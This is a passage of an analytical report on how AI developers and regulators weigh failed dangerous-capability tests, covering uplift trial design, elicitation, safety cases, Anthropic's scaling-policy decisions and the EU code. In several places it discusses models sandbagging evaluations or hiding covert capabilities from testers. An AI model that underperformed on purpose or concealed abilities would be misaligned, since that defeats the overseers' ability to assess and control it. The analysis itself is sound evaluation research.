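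Smaller trials are more likely to produce null results. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 participants that tested whether Beam helped novices more than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The difference was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far from the rest. Reflection concluded from this that neither model offers material uplift to novices. That does not follow, because the two models would also score about the same if both helped a great deal. And if the 20 people were split evenly, a difference would have had to be very large, at least about 1.3 standard deviations, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

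A better practice is to decide beforehand what would count as uplift and who the attacker is. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues did both in a trial for Amazon with 527 usable participants, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). They set a maximum level of education for each kind of weapon, and a minimum for all but nuclear weapons. Chemistry participants, for example, needed at least one college course but could not have finished a chemistry degree. Each participant planned an attack as a fictional attacker with a fixed budget, which was $7,500 for a chemical, biological or radiological weapon and $75,000 for smuggling nuclear material. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

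In the trial by Gupta and colleagues, one group planned with the model from the start, while another planned without it and used it to revise the plan the next day. The trial therefore measured how much the model helped with both writing a plan and improving one. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if both comparisons were statistically significant on the same measure and both gains were at least 10% of the scale. Only the results for radiological weapons met this test.

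Requiring both comparisons to show an effect guards well against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. If each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and the two are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time. A model that helps people write plans but adds little to finished ones would not meet this requirement, although an attacker needs only one good plan. A finding of "no material uplift" for biological weapons is therefore weaker than it sounds, and it applies only to attackers below the education limit.

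Amazon then trained the model against the radiological misuse, updated its content filters and repeated the test. The model no longer exceeded the limits. This second result depends on the safeguards, so it is evidence about what novices could get from the protected model and does not show that the underlying ability had gone.

Trials with trained biologists would cover attackers who are more dangerous than novices. But one of the organisers of the Active Site trial points out in a post for METR (2026) that expert teams are harder to recruit, and that success is harder to define when the work is new. The organiser calls for pilot studies to start now.

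### When the bound expires

A bound based on a comparison with attackers holds only while that comparison remains accurate. Public methods keep improving, so a red team's best effort in January may be within an amateur's reach by December. Barnett and Thiergart accept the approach in principle but not as developers practise it. They also doubt that testers think of every route to harm. Being more skilled than the attackers doesn't help if no tester considers a particular kind of attack.

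Evaluators can respond to the first problem by testing again with the latest published techniques. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing world as a series of short periods in which nothing important changes, and running a new evaluation for each. The next evaluation can also cover new threats that outsiders identify. This is a reasonable answer to Barnett and Thiergart for a hosted model, though the developer cannot take back dangerous help that the model gave before the retest.

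Retesting is slow in uplift trials. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and participants got two newer ones only in its last weeks. The report appeared six months after the final session, and by then Anthropic had gone from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. The METR post proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. On that schedule, if a helpful new model came out just after one trial started, the next trial could be up to six months away. At the pace of the 2025 trial, which took two months for sessions and six for analysis, the result could be published up to 14 months after the model came out.

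The post argues that a faster pace is possible. The trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some biology benchmarks, and adding another model costs little once the participants are there. Setting it up took four people more than a year, but later teams can reuse much of that work. The post adds that a delay of a few months may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten the safeguards.

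That last condition fails if the weights leave the developer's servers. OpenAI tried to allow for this by simulating an attacker before releasing gpt-oss, but no red team can represent everyone who will ever work on an open model. Theft has the same effect as release, so a bound that relies on testers' special access is only as reliable as the company's security. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed that determined states could steal the weights of frontier models.

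Even without stealing a model, a state can hire specialists and buy computation on a scale that a company's red team may not match. The company cannot check whether its team matches a state's, because states keep their abilities secret. Barnett and Thiergart think this problem matters less while models are no better than people, since a state could do the work without a model. It matters more once a model offers something new or makes an attack much cheaper, because a state then has good reason to invest heavily in eliciting that capability.

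Comparing the testers' skill and resources with the adversary's does not work when the adversary is a misaligned model, because the model might be better than any tester at using its own abilities. Neither a bigger red team nor a later retest would show that testers had found everything the model could do.

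## How developers and regulators decide on negative results

Whenever a company releases a model, it has decided, openly or not, how much the model's failed tests count as evidence, even though that problem is unsolved.

### The inability argument

The simplest reason for releasing a model is that it is unable to do serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an inability argument. In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues observe that developers largely relied on such arguments, often without stating them explicitly. Their own inability argument, about hacking, takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use safety cases.

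Developers begin by listing the ways someone could cause serious damage, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues propose testing whether a model can help with at least the easiest of these threats, reasoning that a model that can't is unlikely to help with harder ones.

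The developers' proxy task is a set of capture-the-flag exercises in finding and exploiting flaws. They measure how well non-experts do without the model, and how well a more skilled group, "cybersecurity apprentices", does. Then they test the model, either as an assistant to people or as an agent working alone. If it can't bring non-experts up to the apprentices' level, the developers conclude that it doesn't make non-expert attackers significantly more dangerous.

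The argument is that a model able to do the dangerous task could also pass the proxy, so a model that cannot pass the proxy cannot do the dangerous task. But testers observe only that the model *did not* pass. To conclude that it *cannot*, they need the methods for setting upper bounds, each of which supports a different part of the argument.

| What the developers claim | What supports it | How it could fail |
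|---|---|---|
| They have listed the threats that matter | Advice from outside experts and governments | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| A model that fails the proxy could not help in a real attack | Expert judgement, and the scores of people at each skill level | Evaluators choose tasks the model is bad at |
| The test conditions resemble the attacker's | Uplift trials, and tests of the model as an agent | Participants are less determined than attackers |
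| The score is really below the mark | Enough repeated runs, and independent review | The scoring is wrong, or there are too few runs |
| Better elicitation would not lift it past the mark | Good scaffolds, fine-tuning, effort matched to the attacker's, and a safety margin | A state has better training data than the testers |
| The model did not sandbag | Fine-tuning, and practice on models with known hidden abilities | The examples used in training suit the model badly |

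Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false but suggest that probabilities would be more realistic. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of the six claims in the table. If the claims are independent, the chance that all six hold is 53%. If no two of them are ever false together, the chance is 40%. The model may still be safe if a claim is false, but the argument no longer shows that it is.

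The tests also cover only familiar kinds of attack. For new ones, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that harm could come faster than the response and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

### Making developers state their assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. For an existing model, the developer would have to argue that it has considered every relevant threat, that performance on the proxy tasks is a good measure of performance on the dangerous ones, and that it adequately elicited the model's capabilities.

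Failure at a proxy task shows that a model can't do the dangerous task only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. Any unexpected way to succeed without the proxy skill breaks the argument. For example, a model that talks an employee into revealing a password doesn't need to be good at finding flaws in software to break into a system.

Relying on forecasts about future models also means assuming that developers are tracking everything that improves models, including better data and algorithms, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify many of these assumptions when the risk is misuse by people, but they know of no way to justify the central ones when the risk is models acting on their own.

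"Declare and Justify" proposes that regulation should halt development when tests reveal unacceptable danger or when a developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests. For high-risk systems, those assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". If, as the paper argues, many of them can't be justified well at present, this rule would probably stop most frontier development now. A regulator could instead require developers to disclose their assumptions and justifications without halting development, and outsiders would still learn which assumption a company was least able to defend.

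Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has some of this structure. Its case on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. The report then lists limitations, the first of which is that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. The public version is redacted in places, so outsiders can examine the argument more easily than the evidence for it.

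### What happens when models pass the rule-out tests

Anthropic's decisions show how the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability can become harder to support over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level without surprising advances in widely available elicitation if it wanted to keep its existing safeguards. Otherwise, Anthropic would act as though the model had reached that level.

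Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month. The level in question was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic was uncertain whether the model had reached this level and applied the stricter safeguards anyway, according to the forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*. These safeguards protect against misuse and against theft of the weights by criminals and other non-state attackers.

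Even after this precautionary decision, Anthropic's policy required it to confirm that the model did not need the next higher set of safeguards. This meant running another round of tests and again using the model's failures as evidence.

For the automation of AI research, the policy included a rule-out test, which is chosen so that failing it is evidence that a model lacks a more dangerous ability. As long as a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would assume that it could not do a researcher's job. This is reasonable because a model that can't complete such tasks is unlikely to manage months of research. But passing the test shows only that a model can complete those tasks, so developers can get reassurance from a rule-out test only until a model passes it.

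In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" the benchmark scores below which the company could easily rule out a dangerous level of capability. That level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of it, based mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and a survey of 16 employees.

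None of the 16 respondents believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job with current or near-future elicitation. But some thought it already could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tools, and an experimental scaffold had just doubled one of the model's scores. The respondents' answers therefore depended on how much elicitation they assumed.

The survey is weak evidence in other ways too. Even if the 16 were a random sample of the staff, a result of zero out of 16 would be compatible with up to 17% of employees holding the opposite view, by the formula for zero successes. More importantly, the survey counts opinions, and colleagues who use the same model through the same tools will tend to overlook the same untapped abilities. Surveying more of them would not correct for that.

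Anthropic had prepared for this difficulty after the previous model by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than that one, to the standard required at the higher level. Its compliance with the policy therefore did not depend on such a subjective judgement.

### The zone of ambiguity

Later that month Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 and explained what had gone wrong with the old one. The company had expected models to cross its thresholds visibly, which would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, models came close to the thresholds, and Anthropic could not tell from the tests whether they had crossed them.

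Anthropic gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the quick, easy tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those passes didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not resolved the question.

The zone is the gap between the hardest proxy test that testers can run and the danger itself, and its size depends on the field. Testers can run a complete simulated network attack, but they can't ethically test whether a model helps someone make and release a pathogen. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the threshold for dangerous ability was better defined in hacking than it would be in biology, and that in hacking, experts could watch models pass the milestones leading up to it.

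Harder tests would narrow the gap, but models are also reaching the limits of tests run outside the companies. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put the 50% time horizon of an early Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with a 95% range from 8.5 to 55 hours. An estimate that uncertain can't show that a model is below a threshold of, say, 40 hours.

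Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and gives less weight to whether each model has crossed a capability threshold. This makes sense when tests can't determine whether a model has crossed it, but it also gives the company more discretion. For example, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, although the policy did not require this, according to the online summary *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*.

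### How Anthropic argues that an ability is absent now

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone, with safeguards that block risky work in biology and hacking. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users in Claude Mythos 5.1. In the system card, Anthropic assesses the model against two levels of biological and chemical danger.

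At the lower level, CB-1, a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. At the higher level, CB-2, it can replace the rare expertise needed to develop new ones, so a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic set thresholds for "notable" ability on its automated tests.

| Test | Relevant level | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
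|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human participants | Above it |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | The score of a specialised protein model | Above it |

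Anthropic assumes that the model has reached CB-1, without claiming to know it, and applies the matching safeguards. It discounts the one clear failure in the table because the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not. Anthropic plans to drop that test.

Anthropic concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, even though it passed both automated tests. Those tests were early indicators, "necessary but insufficient" for the dangerous ability, so passing them does not show that the model has the ability, though failing them would have been reassuring. Anthropic relied instead on the observations of experts who worked with the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas, went along with poor questions instead of challenging them, misreported the conclusions of real papers, and confidently gave figures that turned out to be guesses. No expert has yet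 rated any model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

These weaknesses may reflect poor elicitation, just as a low score may. Anthropic says that better prompting and scaffolding partly fixed them, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort. The experts mostly used an earlier helpful-only version of the model, in which Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were more pronounced. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence.

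One exercise suggests the opposite. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. Five teams are too few to establish much, and planning a defence differs from building a weapon. But CB-2 is defined by whether a model can replace scarce expertise, so the exercise is more direct evidence than a list of the model's faults.

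*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, also concludes that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It objects that the decision may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged the model's help with chemical weapons, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check. It also suggests that the model was poorly elicited on the RNA task. The model had a million tokens, worth about $50, whereas the people had two to three hours of time that would cost $150 to $250 an hour.

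Anthropic's own results give this suspicion some support. In a second version of the task, the model had twice as many tokens, 24 hours instead of two to run its tools, and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. It did better on every measure. The old reports may account for much of the improvement, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tokens and time, but the first scores were clearly not the model's best.

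Anthropic has given up its old tests for ruling out the ability to automate AI research. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them, so it did not run them on Mythos 5.1. A model now crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, which Anthropic assesses by looking for a sustained doubling of the pace. Staff who used the model every day thought it was not close to replacing them, particularly the senior ones, and Anthropic's internal measures did not show a doubling. Anthropic still rates the risk as low, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests no longer discriminate between models and there are early signs of acceleration.

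METR (2026) adds an independent judgement on this point, based mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It received no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary.

### Arguing from one model to the next

Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Part of its argument was that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2.

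Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work, but any error in judging the earlier model carries over to the new one. Small improvements can also add up unnoticed. If experts can detect only differences of ten points or more, four successive models could each improve by eight points without anyone reporting a difference, and the last would be 32 points above the starting point. To catch this, testers need to compare each new model with a fixed level as well as with its predecessor.

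The November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains figures that could serve this purpose. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes the card, reports that graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the participants' biology reports without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again found that the model judged novelty and technical detail poorly. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but wants Anthropic to state what higher number would have changed the decision. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how close 15 days was to the threshold.

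Mowshowitz disputes the decision on AI research. He cites a METR estimate, published a few days before the release, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9-fold and possibly up to threefold. In a separate assessment based on less information, METR (2026) considered it unlikely, though uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate such research. If the 1.9 measures the same thing as Anthropic's doubling, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof, because a central estimate of 1.9 with a range extending to three can't establish either that the pace has doubled or that it hasn't.

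### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU's code

In July 2025, OpenAI made a decision like the one on Claude Opus 4. It rated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse and carry out tasks by itself, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the rating as a precaution.

Less than a month later, OpenAI rated its fine-tuned version of gpt-oss below High and released the gpt-oss weights. ChatGPT agent and gpt-oss are different models, but a precautionary High rating also had different consequences for each. ChatGPT agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could add the safeguards that a High rating required and still sell the product. The same rating would probably have prevented the release of gpt-oss as an open-weight model. OpenAI therefore needed evidence that gpt-oss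 was below High, and it did far more work to get that evidence than it had done for ChatGPT agent.

Google DeepMind sets a warning threshold, called an alert threshold, below each dangerous capability level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level but that a revised version might within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. An alert lets a company respond when a model is close to the dangerous level without claiming that the model is dangerous. But the company still needs an upper bound on the model's capability to show that the model is below that level.

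Governments have begun to require developers to put some of this reasoning in writing. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 mentions laws in California and New York that make frontier developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains more specific duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

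The code's Safety and Security chapter requires elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and that minimises the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. It lists techniques such as scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and more computation. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and must test it with tools and scaffolds similar to those it will have when deployed.

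Developers must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements in capability after the assessment, for under-elicitation, and for safeguards that work less well than the developer expects. Developers may also consider how accurate similar past assessments were. A developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable with the margin included.

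This formally puts the burden of proof on the developer, but much depends on how regulators interpret it, because the code does not set the size of the margin and developers have little evidence for calculating one.

### Who should have to prove what

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* identifies a bias in how companies apply thresholds like CB-2. A company needs evidence of nearly everything that goes into a new weapon to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, but it needs to find only one missing step to conclude that the model has not. This rule favors "not crossed" even when everyone applies it honestly.

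The opposite rule, under which a company acts whenever it can't rule out danger, has a drawback too, because safeguards that block dangerous questions also block harmless ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The safeguards therefore still block some scientists' work because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated. But the size of the cut shows that a developer can greatly reduce this burden after release.

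Anthropic found that precaution also weakens the public case for alarm. When a company treats a model as dangerous because it can't tell whether it is, other companies and governments learn little about the actual danger. The company also has less reason to find out. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. Companies could address this by publishing the probability separately from the decision. A government would learn much more from "We apply the CB-1 safeguards and think it 60% likely that the model has reached CB-1" than from "we treat it as CB-1".

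The right burden of proof also depends on what the company would do. Let q be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability despite the failed tests, L the harm to expect if it does, r the share of that harm that a precaution would prevent, and C the precaution's cost. The precaution is worth taking if

q > C / (rL)

Suppose the harm would be $10 billion. Safeguards that cost $20 million and prevent half of it are worthwhile if q is above 0.4%. A delay that costs $1 billion and prevents all of it is worthwhile only if q is above 10%. In the earlier example of Bayes' theorem, a failed test lowered the probability from 30% to 8%. At 8%, the delay is no longer worthwhile, but the safeguards still are, by a wide margin.

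These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the harm from a biological attack precisely. The comparison still explains why a company can reasonably add a filter on weak evidence but demand stronger evidence before it cancels a product. A failed test has to be most convincing before an open release, because the harm in the formula then includes everything people might do with the model later. This lowers the value of q at which the company should withhold the model.

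The formula doesn't account for the company's incentives. The company that runs the tests also earns the revenue from a release, and Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly. The forum post's remedy is to set intermediate warning levels in advance, each tied to something a company can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how much correction the model needs. If there were evidence that a step had become easier, the company would have to respond or justify not responding.

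Anthropic already collects numbers that would suit a threshold set in advance. If it had committed to stricter measures for any model that graders estimated saved more than ten days of work, Claude Opus 5.5 would have fallen below the threshold at 8.4 days and Mythos 5.2 would have exceeded it at 15. Ten days would have been an arbitrary choice, and a poor one if saved time had little to do with real danger. But critics could have challenged it before the results came in, when nobody yet knew which threshold would delay a release.
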